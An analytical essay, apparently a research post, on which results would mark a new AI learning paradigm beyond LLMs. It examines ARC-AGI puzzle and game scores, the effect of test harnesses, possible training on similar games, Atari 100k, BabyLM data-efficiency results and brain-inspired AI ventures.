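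Specialised design is harder to judge. Telling a transformer which row and column each cell belongs to gives it knowledge about grids. This makes the comparison with people fairer, since they see a grid as a flat surface and not as a string of numbers. But it also means that a 20-point gain, like the one in Vakde's ablation, can come entirely from presenting the same data in a better form. A check that rejects answers of the wrong size goes further, because it encodes something its builder noticed about ARC.

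Synthetic data can hide the most outside help, because a small network trained on puzzles an LLM invented benefits from the LLM's own training, much as a distilled model does. Vakde dislikes even the rotated and recoloured variants that all these networks rely on. Those variants are a milder case because they add no new rules, but the network does learn from them that a rule stays the same when the colours change, which it would otherwise have to discover.

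Finally, a score on the public puzzles is weaker evidence than one on hidden puzzles, even when the system was never trained on internet text. Its builders may try hundreds of settings on the public puzzles and keep those that do best. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists outside submissions but leaves visitors to validate them. HRM's score fell 9 points under verification, which gives some idea of how far public and hidden scores can differ, although part of the drop came from the harder puzzles in the hidden set.

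### How a better learner could do badly

ARC could also miss the system observers are looking for. The puzzles assume core knowledge, and people have spent years seeing and handling things before they meet an ARC grid. A brain-like system trained to navigate a building might learn a lot about solid objects and still fail to solve puzzles made of coloured squares. If its builders instead trained it only on the official puzzles, 1,000 small grids might be too few to teach it the same ideas.

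The ARC contests also favour builders who tune a system to ARC. Swapping one component of TRM lowered its score from 44.6% to 29.6% on ARC version 1 and from 85% to zero on mazes. Developers of a general learner might refuse to choose components to suit ARC because they want one design for everything. They would then lose to a specialist, even if their algorithm learned more from most kinds of experience.

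A low score from a new kind of system is therefore weak evidence against it. A missing score is even weaker evidence, because a small group working on a copy of the cortex might not be interested in puzzle contests.

### A threshold that would count

HRM's 41% looked impressive partly because nobody had said in advance what a small system should achieve. "A network with fewer than 100 million parameters passes 40% on the public version 1 puzzles" would now be a nearly useless signpost, because ordinary transformers reach that score in an afternoon and Cognizant's fastest version reaches it in 17 minutes. For illustration, an observer who thinks a shift has a 10% chance of being under way might give such a result a probability of 0.95 if it is and 0.9 if it is not. Seeing the result would raise her 10% to 10.5%.

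A result on the static puzzles would deserve much more attention if it met four conditions:

- **Score.** The system solves at least 60% of a hidden version 2 set, about the average human score, and someone other than its builders runs the test.
- **Training.** It starts from random weights and uses no LLM's weights, answers or invented puzzles. Its total training compute stays below 2 × 10²² operations, a thousandth of GPT-4's.
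- **Ablation.** A well-tuned transformer with the same data, compute, position codes and voting scores no more than half as much.
- **Breadth.** The same learning algorithm, with changes only to how data goes in and out, also learns something other than static grids from little experience. The games of version 3 would be one possibility.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but each condition rules out an explanation that has already applied to a real system. Every small system here that trained from scratch used far less compute than the limit, so the compute condition alone would set the bar too low. None of them comes near 60% on version 2. HRM also fails the ablation, because an untuned transformer came within 5 points of it. Vakde's and Cognizant's systems can't pass that condition because they are transformers. AlexNot has the best claim to breadth, since Case and Danger made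 another version that recovers known differential equations from a few noisy measurements. But AlexNot's score on version 2 is less than a quarter of what the first condition requires.

Suppose the observer gives a 20% chance that such a result would appear within a year if a shift were under way, and a 2% chance if it were not. Seeing the result would raise her belief in a shift from 10% to about 53%. A year without it would lower her belief only to about 8%, because she thinks the first signs of even a real successor would probably appear somewhere other than these puzzles.

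## Agents that learn new games in as few actions as people

The games in ARC-AGI-3 seemed better than the static puzzles for detecting a new kind of learner. A puzzle gives the solver all the information at the start, but a player has to find out how a game works by making moves, and wasted moves lower the score. The games therefore test an already trained system's *adaptation efficiency*.

There were reasons to expect LLMs to do badly at learning new games in few actions. An LLM's weights stay fixed while it plays, so anything it learns about a game has to be in the text it is working from. It also learned much of what it knows by predicting text that people had written, which gives little practice in deciding what to try next. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* contrasts recalling the right answer with exploring, planning and adapting in an entirely new environment. Before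 the launch, ARC Prize expected that even an AI that could finish a game might need far more exploratory moves than a person.

The early results fitted this expectation. StochasticGoose, the small network that won the preview contest in summer 2025, completed 18 levels across three private games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. It scored 12.58%, and the runner-up scored 6.71%. When the full version came out in March 2026, no frontier model reached 1%. The games were different, so the scores aren't closely comparable, but a small network seemed to make some progress where the largest LLMs made almost none.

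### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at the launch with 0.37%, The Decoder reported, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.26%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% and Grok 4.20 scored zero. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays along with the models' reasoning and found that in one common failure, a model correctly identified what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

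OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that time allowed testing on the games only at the model's High setting, so 30.2% may not be its best possible score.

Then in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with ARC Prize's standard software, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with software suited to OpenAI's models. With the OpenAI-suited software, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and on average it used 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had not expected this result. It now describes a pattern closer to all-or-nothing, in which a frontier model that has understood a game's mechanics generally plays about as efficiently as a person. If so, the score depends mainly on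 how many games a model understands, which may be why it rose in jumps.

Others soon caught up. The table gives scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, with version 2 of the static puzzles for comparison.

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Version 2 (puzzles) | Version 3 (games) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | 83.9% | 72.44% |
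| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 94.2% | 96.37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October version | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100% |

The list omits the software used to get each score. Astra's entry matches its better result, so the other high scores may also depend on software that suits the model.

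Google and Anthropic both passed 97% within ten weeks of Astra. The three companies more likely all extended methods they already shared, or all began to train for this kind of game, than adopted a new learning algorithm at almost the same time. The smaller models in the table show that skill at the puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on version 2, yet Sonnet's score on the games is 28 times higher.

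### What a model can remember between moves

A harness is the software around a model in a test, and it determines what the model remembers between steps and which tools it has. An argument over harnesses began in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which surprised its developers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

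The first was that after every move, the harness deleted the private reasoning Sol had written before acting. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans or insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time.

Second, the harness dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One screen has 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold about 42 screens. In a longer game, the model lost its record of the opening moves, which included much of its exploration.

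OpenAI replaced both features with settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the private reasoning in the record. *Compaction* summarises the record when it gets too long, instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

Comparing the 38.3% with the official 7.8%, as some accounts do, exaggerates the gain, because the 7.8% is for the semi-private games, where the model scored lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* similarly compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set. If Sol's score had dropped between the two sets in the same proportion as before, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private set, behind Opus 5. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%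 on the public games, which is higher than even the improved Sol.

Sol's weights were the same in both runs, but the amount of information it could carry from one move to the next changed. Much of what it learned about a particular game must therefore have been in the running record. The harness erased part of that record, so the official score partly measured forgetting that the test imposed. Training still matters, because it teaches a model to draw the right conclusions from its record.

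Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's case. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or with knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize now reports two results. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and compacts long conversations. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much this matters:

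| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

With the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference to the score, and each run cost at least a third less than the same run with the Standard harness. At the setting in the last row, Astra's score rose by more than 61 points with the adapter. If Astra really does no private reasoning at that setting, there was no reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain would have come from keeping a better record of the game. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

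The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models on equal terms. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing an AI with a person, because the human testers could remember what they were thinking a minute earlier.

### When the builders do the learning

A harness can also supply knowledge that the model never had to find. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score shows that the model could read the screen and send valid moves, so the zero shows that the strategy came from people who had studied the first game and was useless for the second. In that case the builders did most of the learning. The ARC Prize Foundation made the same point in April by entering a harness containing as much human intelligence as possible on its community leaderboard, where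 it scored 95.3% on the public games.

Other harnesses contain a general method and leave the model to discover the rules. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe one called Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model first decides which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts how each action will change them, and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. When a prediction fails, it revises the program. It plans its next moves by trying them out inside the program, which uses no actions in the real game.

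With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 98.98%, all without changes to the models' weights. Both scores are somewhat generous because the team used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80, then kept the better score. The games were also public, and nobody outside the team has verified the results. But the rise from 13.3% to 95.35% is probably too large for reruns alone to explain.

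Here, what the agent learns about a game ends up in a program that people can read. This can produce a lot of code. In a similar system, described in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3*, the agent wrote 734 scripts for 25 games.

The ARC Prize Foundation had predicted that models would absorb the best ideas from such harnesses, as they had absorbed step-by-step reasoning. Astra seems to be an example. It had no code tools in the Standard harness, but it wrote itself notes in a code-like shorthand that recorded where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in what order. When ARC Prize gave it tools in a separate harness called PRO-LONG, Astra built a small software library for some games. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find a path, two more for combat and patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against the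 screen.

All this is strong evidence that AI could learn new games in about as few actions as people without a new learning algorithm. LLMs already available in July came close to the maximum score on the public games once suitable software organised their work. Outsiders can't inspect Astra, so they can't rule out an unannounced new component, but its results can be explained without one.

The results also don't refute Byrnes's argument that fixed weights will limit what LLMs can learn. The rules of a small game fit into a page of notes, so a model could learn them and still fail his proposed experiment with linear algebra textbooks, which requires a model to build up many concepts that depend on one another.

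### Practice on similar games

The rise may also have been so fast because developers trained their models on games like these. Opus 5 was the first model to raise serious suspicion of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed it after the format had become public. The company could have had people label useful actions and failed attempts in similar puzzles, then rewarded the model for exploring, planning and correcting itself. Such training would not require access to the hidden games, and Anthropic has not explained the gain.

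Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, while Anthropic's Fable models scored about 20%. If Opus 5 had become a much better learner in general, it should also have pulled ahead on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games maintained by Guanghan Ning. It scored 43.4 there, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

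In one game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised a familiar kind of game rather than discovered the rules by playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thought training on data from the same genre would produce these results, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used.

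Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results did not rule out broader gains in reasoning. He argued that recognising a conventional puzzle might not show how well a model handles new ones, and that one bad result on an unusual game could be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games while trailing it by a wide margin overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

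By the end, the two men mostly agreed that Opus 5 had improved in general, and had improved most on the test that everyone was watching. Ning expects the narrower skill to spread as researchers add harder cases. He says this happened in coding, where models mastered simple benchmarks before they became useful programmers. This could plausibly lead to general ability, but it works by giving models more experience, so it doesn't show that they need less.

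The same doubt applies to Astra and every model that has since scored above 96%. A score on a private benchmark like Witness would now be more informative than another perfect score on version 3. If a model did equally well on unfamiliar games from a different designer, practice on ARC-like games would be a much weaker explanation for its scores.

### Small open models on Kaggle

A method that needs little compute should have its best chance in a contest that limits compute. ARC Prize (2026) runs one on the competition site Kaggle. Entries run under strict compute limits, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, and they have no internet access, so they can't call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. To win a prize, entrants must publish their code, so outsiders can see how the winning systems work.

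The first milestone prizes, for the leading entries at the end of June, all went to systems built on open LLMs. ARC Prize (2026) reported that the winner was The Duck, from Tufa Labs. It uses Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, and treats each game as a coding problem. The program loads the game's state into Python, and the model reasons, runs code, takes an action, looks at the result and repeats. It can view the screen as a picture or as a grid of characters, or zoom in on one region. It discards the oldest messages so that it can play indefinitely, a practice OpenAI had blamed for part of Sol's low score.

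Reki and Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad took second and third place with systems built on Gemma-4-31B, a model with 31 billion parameters. Both systems show the model pictures of the board and have it choose actions directly, without writing code. Reki's system adds a few fixed rules, such as preferring to click small shapes that look like buttons and giving up on a type of object if clicking it has never changed anything. Murad's framework could generate several candidate actions and pick the best, but his highest-scoring run had those features switched off.

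Tufa Labs likewise found that hand-made tools hurt its model, and credited its gains to better base models and to using images as well as text. Tufa Labs had won the preview with StochasticGoose, a small network, but won the first milestone a year later with an LLM. This suggests that the small network was not the more promising approach, since its developers were the people most likely to know if it was.

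The June rankings don't decide the contest. The second milestone closed on 30 September and submissions closed on 2 November, with final results due on 4 December. A winner that used no LLM would be a surprise and would deserve a close look, whatever its score. The top three systems in June all used one.

The ARC Prize community leaderboard, which has no such limits on compute, shows much the same pattern. Nearly all of its entries for version 3 are agents built around LLMs, and many of the best have the LLM write a program that simulates the game. The closest to an exception is a system from May that keeps updating its weights from one game and level to the next. This is closer to what Byrnes has in mind, but the system was neither the best nor the cheapest. Its reported score on the public games was 63.1%, at a cost of $4,788. By the end of July, the leaderboard had three agents with reported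 scores of 99% or more, all of which build programs or test rules against past play.

### Charging a system for what it already knows

In March 2026, an AI that learned new games in as few actions as people would have been a reasonable sign of a new paradigm to watch for. LLMs reached that level within six months. Someone who had chosen this sign should hardly change her belief in a rival paradigm, because ordinary progress turned out to be enough. She might reasonably raise her estimate of how far LLMs can go.

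The sign would become informative again if a system learned new games in as few actions as people after far less training, for example by starting from random weights and using less than 2 × 10²² operations in total, a thousandth of what GPT-4 needed. Its builders would have to count every practice game as training, including games invented by an LLM. Otherwise, they could repeat what Anthropic may have done with Opus 5. Someone else would also have to test the system on hidden games. Under those conditions, even the 30% that Opus 5 reached in July would be better evidence of a new learning algorithm than GPT-6.2's 100%.

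Equal scores at a small fraction of the cost would also be interesting, but they could more easily appear without a new paradigm. In May, an LLM system called DreamTeam had a reported score of 38.1% on the public games, at a cost of $18,000. In July, another called baseline1 had a reported score of 99.0% for $400, which is 45 times cheaper. That is $16 a game, slightly less than the roughly $17.78 that ARC Prize paid a human tester who finished one. If LLM agents can become that much cheaper in ten weeks, a rival that is only ten times cheaper to run may just have better software. A cost of a few cents a game would be harder to explain that way, unless the system contained a small model trained on a larger one's answers.

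A better learning algorithm could still score poorly on these games at first. Without pretraining, a system might have to use some of its counted moves to learn that objects persist when they move, which an LLM has already learned in pretraining. Testers could avoid this by letting the system learn such things beforehand, as long as they included that experience in its total.

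## Learning from no more data than a person gets

The models that needed no more actions than people to learn ARC-AGI-3's games had already trained on far more text than anyone could read. *From-scratch sample efficiency* counts that text as part of a model's experience. By this measure, people seem to be far ahead of LLMs, and a brain-like learner should close much of the gap. A system that learned as much as a person from as little experience therefore looks like the most direct sign of a new learning algorithm. But a narrow form of this sign appeared in video games several years ago, and no general successor followed.

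### Counting a child's words

Children process the grammar of sentences much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). A child who kept hearing words at that rate would reach about 130 million by thirteen. Current LLMs typically train on trillions of words, according to the same review, and one trillion is about 7,700 times the thirteen-year-old's total.

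These ratios exaggerate the difference in learning ability, because an LLM also learns chemistry, law and dozens of languages from its trillions of words. A fairer measure is how much text a model needs to learn what a child knows. For grammar it may need surprisingly little, since Bazin and colleagues find that small models do much of their learning within the first 10 million words.

Another objection is that children don't learn from words alone. A child awake for twelve hours a day has had about 57,000 hours of sight, touch and movement by age thirteen. Adults also point at things while they talk, which helps children work out what words mean. If this experience supplies much of what children know about language, counting only words makes them look like more efficient learners than they are.

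Sight can't be essential to learning language, since children born blind also learn to talk. Pictures have so far done little for small language models. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train models on about as many words as a child gets, had a track for models that also learned from images. No entry in that track beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and only one team entered it in 2025, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. The organisers' image models scored about 55 on language tasks, while the best of their text-only models scored 63. But half of the image models' words came from captions, and the fixed encoding of the pictures may have held the entrants back. The results show that nobody has yet made good use of pictures at this scale, but they are weak evidence of how much sight helps a child learn language.

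Counting a person's data from birth may also leave out what evolution contributed. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that what children hear is consistent with infinitely many grammars, so they must be born with constraints that rule out most of those grammars. If he is right, the omission is important. As Byrnes points out, the brain's design has to fit in a small genome, which limits how many facts evolution could have stored there, but a few useful constraints might still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. An algorithm with such constraints built in could be a real successor to LLMs, as long as the constraints helped with more than one kind of task.

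### Two hours of Atari

Games make it easier to count experience, because a program can start from random weights and play for a fixed time. A benchmark called Atari 100k allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 old video games. Each decision lasts four frames (*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, 2026), so a program plays each game for 400,000 frames, or just under two hours at 60 frames a second. Researchers convert the points in each game to a scale on which random play scores 0 and the average person scores 1. They often report the average of the middle half of the results, so that a few very easy games don't dominate.

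Two programs stand out in the benchmark's history. EfficientZero (2021) learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports that BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster", 2023) reached superhuman performance without planning. BBF estimates how much future reward each action will bring, then corrects the estimates as rewards arrive.

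BBF gets more out of two hours of play largely by training on the record of that play many times. An earlier program of the same kind, DQN, made one learning update for every four decisions. BBF did best with eight updates for every decision, 32 times as many. A network trained so often on so little data tends to fit it too closely. BBF's designers counter this by periodically resetting part of the network and steadily shrinking its weights. They also train it to predict how its internal description of the screen will change, so it can learn even when it scores no points.

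Feigenbaum and colleagues ran BBF again in 2026 with only two updates per decision, to save compute. They compared it with a version that had a much wider network, and with a team of five BBF networks that average their estimates:

| Program | Parameters | Training compute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBF | about 39 million | 1 | 0.84 |
| BBF with a wider network | about 210 million | 14 times | 0.72 |
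| Five BBF networks | about 195 million | 8 times | 0.96 |

The wider network probably did worse because it overfitted. With five separate networks, the errors partly cancel out, and the score rises from 0.84 to 0.96 on the same amount of play. This takes eight times the computation. The underlying learning method is still BBF's.

These programs are in one sense more efficient than people, because a program that scores 1 has had two hours of experience in total, while the person it matches has had many years. The comparison is misleading because the person can also do thousands of other things. BBF trains a new network for each game and carries nothing over to the next. The benchmark also leaves out games that need advanced exploration or memory, and the game waits while the program computes its next action.

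None of this grew into a general system. In January 2026, *From Observations to Events* still used the benchmark to compare programs that learn models of their games, and in November Feigenbaum and colleagues were still building on BBF and testing it on the same 26 games. The most capable general systems of those years were LLMs. Someone who in 2020 had chosen "human-level play after two hours" as the sign of a new paradigm would have seen it within three years and wrongly concluded that one was overtaking LLMs.

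### From the simulator to a real joystick

A robot faces a harder version of the same test, because events continue while it decides what to do. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot, built at the company Keen Technologies, that watches a small screen through a camera and pushes an ordinary Atari joystick. The delay between picture and movement is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time, not counting the time the network needs to choose an action.

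The robot learned six games by playing them, with four or five runs for each. The runs took about 145 hours in total without human help, or five to six hours each. That is two or three times the playing time Atari 100k allows. The team measured average reward over time, so their results don't convert directly to the benchmark's human scale.

Javed and colleagues tested whether existing algorithms could learn reliably on a physical device, and found that they could. This is useful for robotics, but because the algorithms weren't new, it isn't evidence of a new paradigm. The programs could also do significantly worse when the conditions in which they played differed slightly from those in which they had learned, whereas people who have learned a game on one joystick can usually play it on another. The researchers conclude that robots need to keep learning on the device they are using.

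### What BabyLM's models can and can't learn

BabyLM has run the equivalent test for language since 2023. Its two main English tracks limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words. BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, gives a model 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence, so guessing scores about 50%.

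On the grammar test, the best models in Bazin and colleagues' review scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. Individual people agree with the expected answers roughly 90% of the time, so a model trained on no more text than a person gets comes fairly close to a human score. Charpentier and colleagues found that some BabyLM models do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

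Other tests show how narrow this success is. After training on 10 million words, GPT-2, an early LLM design, scored only 65% on a set of rarer constructions and did little better than chance on how English forms questions. EWoK, another test in the contest, covers basic facts about the world, and guessing again scores 50%. In September 2026, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reported the highest EWoK score so far in the 100-million-word track, 59.5%.

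The organisers found a more basic limitation when they tried to replace some of their fine-tuning tests with ordinary prompts. Models trained on so little text could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt, as LLMs routinely do. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of training, far more than the contest allows. This gap is serious because LLMs adapted to ARC's games by learning from the prompt.

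### What the winners changed

The most successful BabyLM method so far is GPT-BERT, which won in 2024. It is a transformer that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. In 2025 the winners on language tasks kept the same architecture and changed which words the model had to fill in. In the 10-million-word track, Edman and Fraser hid the words their model predicted least accurately, and scored 58.3, one point above the best GPT-BERT baseline. The winner of the 100-million-word track used a diffusion method, which trains a model to restore text with varying amounts missing. It scored 58.4, well below GPT-BERT's 63.0.

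Ideas borrowed from how children learn have done less well. Many teams have tried training models on simple sentences before complicated ones, but hand-designed orderings don't help consistently. The kind of text also matters little. Bazin and colleagues describe GPT-2 models that got the same grammar score whether they learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children or from the same amount of Wikipedia. Either Wikipedia is as good as conversation for learning grammar, or children use something in speech that these models miss.

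In 2026 BabyLM replaced its image and interaction tracks with one for English, Dutch and Chinese. The entries published so far still modify the transformer. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* changes the attention mechanism and beats the official GPT-2 baseline on eight of nine tests, but it also uses more parameters and a different training method, so it is unclear which change helped. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a small transformer that runs the same layers several times. With 12 million parameters and 10 million words of training data, the model scored 71.2% on BLiMP, compared with 71.7% for an official GPT-BERT baseline with 31 million parameters.

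That baseline is about nine points below the 81% in Bazin and colleagues' review, although both models are versions of GPT-BERT and learned from 10 million words. One likely reason is a limit on how many times a model can study the same text. The contest at first had no such limit, but the organisers imposed one after noticing in 2024 that extra passes raised scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the current limit for the smaller track as 100 million words in total, or ten passes. The two models also used different text and different mixes of the two training tasks, so repetition may explain only part of the gap.

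### Buying data efficiency with compute

Repetition is one of several ways to use more compute to learn more from the same data. The clearest study of these methods is by Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained ordinary transformers on 200 million tokens of web text, roughly as much language as a teenager has heard, and asked how good a model could get with unlimited compute.

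With the standard approach, models that made too many passes over the text started to memorise it and got worse at predicting new text. Making them bigger helped only up to a point, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this with weight decay, a common technique that pulls the weights towards zero during training. The largest models needed more than 30 times the usual amount. With that change, every increase in size improved the predictions.

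They then trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, much as Feigenbaum and colleagues later did with BBF. To measure the benefit, they calculated how much more text the standard approach would need to do equally well. They also fitted curves to the results to estimate how good they would be with unlimited compute.

| Method | Best result from models they trained | Estimated limit |
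|---|---|---|
| One large model with stronger weight decay | 2.09 times the data | 2.29 times |
| Several such models, averaged | 3.75 times the data | 5.17 times |

The 3.75 came from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Developers who wanted the best model for their compute would normally train a model with only 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens, in a single pass. If each of the five large models made 16 passes, as the researchers' rule for ensembles implies, training them took 140 × 5 × 16 = 11,200 times as much computation as training that small model. This is scaling in its usual sense, with extra compute substituting for extra data.

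More compute helps only if it is used well. BBF's wider network used 14 times the compute and got a lower score, and Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between compute and results in BabyLM's two main English tracks. Researchers had to discover that stronger weight decay and averaging would work, but these are improvements to the training of ordinary transformers, and any LLM developer can adopt them.

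Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. As text becomes scarcer relative to compute, LLM companies will probably invest more in data efficiency. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), for example, tests transformers that reuse their layers, and points out that BabyLM limits data but not computation. Data efficiency is therefore likely to improve even if LLMs have no rival, so a fivefold or tenfold gain would be poor evidence that one exists.

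The gains so far are also small compared with the gap between LLMs and people. If the full 5.17-fold gain carried over to an LLM trained on a trillion words, the model would still need about 1,500 times as many words as a teenager has heard. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more data, but their analysis is preliminary and tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens. They got a more striking result by giving a Llama model extra training in mathematics, where eight models trained on 4 billion tokens and averaged together beat one trained on all 73 billion. Llama had already been through its full pretraining, however, so this shows efficient adaptation rather than efficient learning from scratch.

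### Experience that doesn't appear in the total

A system's official data budget can leave out much of what shaped it, and tuning is the easiest part to overlook. If a team tries 200 settings on an Atari game, with two hours of play for each, the final program officially learned from two hours of play, but 400 hours went into designing it. The program starts fresh each time, but its designers remember what worked. BabyLM asks entrants to report the compute they used in development, and Charpentier and colleagues admit that teams with more compute still have an advantage in tuning.

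Designers also build in their own knowledge. Coded markers beside the picture show Keen's robot the edges of the screen and signal the rewards, so it doesn't have to discover where the game is or what counts as success. Its network receives each joystick movement already split into vertical, horizontal and fire. These are sensible choices for a test of robot learning, but a child gets no such labels. Vakde calls such aids cheating in work on ARC, and sees researchers' continued need for them as a sign that breakthroughs remain to be made.

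Training on text from an LLM can hide an even larger reliance on outside data. A third of the training text for the 2024 BabyLM winner came from Cosmopedia, a collection of articles and stories that an LLM wrote. The contest's interaction track also let a Llama model act as teacher. In the winning entry of 2025, the small model continued a story, and Llama scored the result for coherence, readability and creativity. The small model stayed within its limit of 100 million words, but the scores passed on some of what Llama had learned from vastly more text. The rules allowed this, and children have teachers too, but those teachers learned from a human amount of data.

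### One algorithm, many tasks, a human budget

Each result so far meets only part of the standard. GPT-BERT learns grammar from as much text as a person encounters, but it learns little else. BBF masters a game from two hours of play, but can only play that game. To count as a sign of a new paradigm, a result would have to show one unmodified algorithm learning many different tasks with no more data or compute than a person uses.

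The system would start from random weights and receive no more than about 100 million words and 57,000 hours of sight, sound and action. Its total computation, including every tuning run, would stay below 3 × 10²³ operations, which is one estimate of the computation in a human lifetime. After training, a single network should be able to hold a conversation, learn an unfamiliar subject from a textbook, pick up new video games through a camera in a couple of hours each, and handle objects it has not seen before. People outside the project would choose the tasks after the builders had fixed the settings.

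The limit on compute would not be enough by itself. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Kim and colleagues' five models took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations to train, less than a two-thousandth of the human allowance. An ordinary transformer could therefore use far more compute on the same words and stay within the limit. The testers would also have to train the best transformer they could on the same experience with the same compute. The result would point to a better algorithm only if that transformer did much worse.

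No published system comes close to this standard, but this is only weak evidence against a shift, because few companies would spend years training a machine on a child's experience when they could give it the whole internet. A successor whose only advantage was in compute would also fail the test. A more practical sign would be a single algorithm that, with the same settings, beats GPT-BERT on BabyLM's text and BBF on Atari 100k. Such an algorithm would still be far from general intelligence, but neither text prediction nor practice at games could explain both results.

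## Results from companies building brain-inspired AI

An algorithm that learned both language and video games from little experience would probably come from people trying to find one. Several well-funded companies are now trying, and some take their ideas from neuroscience. Since 2025 they have reported small models that learn games in fewer steps, solve puzzles more cheaply or train on less text than better-known systems. So far, each company has produced one or two interesting results, and the tests are too different to show a rate of progress.

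### What each venture takes from the brain

NeuroAI is a loose term for both using findings about the brain to design AI and using AI to study the brain. Dina (2026), in *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*, applies the term to Hemispheric, whose 6-billion-parameter model reads brain activity without surgery. Hemispheric could succeed without anyone having found a new learning algorithm.

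The ventures that do build AI from ideas about the brain borrow quite different things:

| Venture | What it borrows | Main results | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousand Brains Project | the cortical column as a repeated learning unit | Monty, on 3D objects | published results in July 2025 |
| VERSES | active inference, a theory of how brains learn and act | AXIOM, on ten simple games | ended its AI work in June 2026 |
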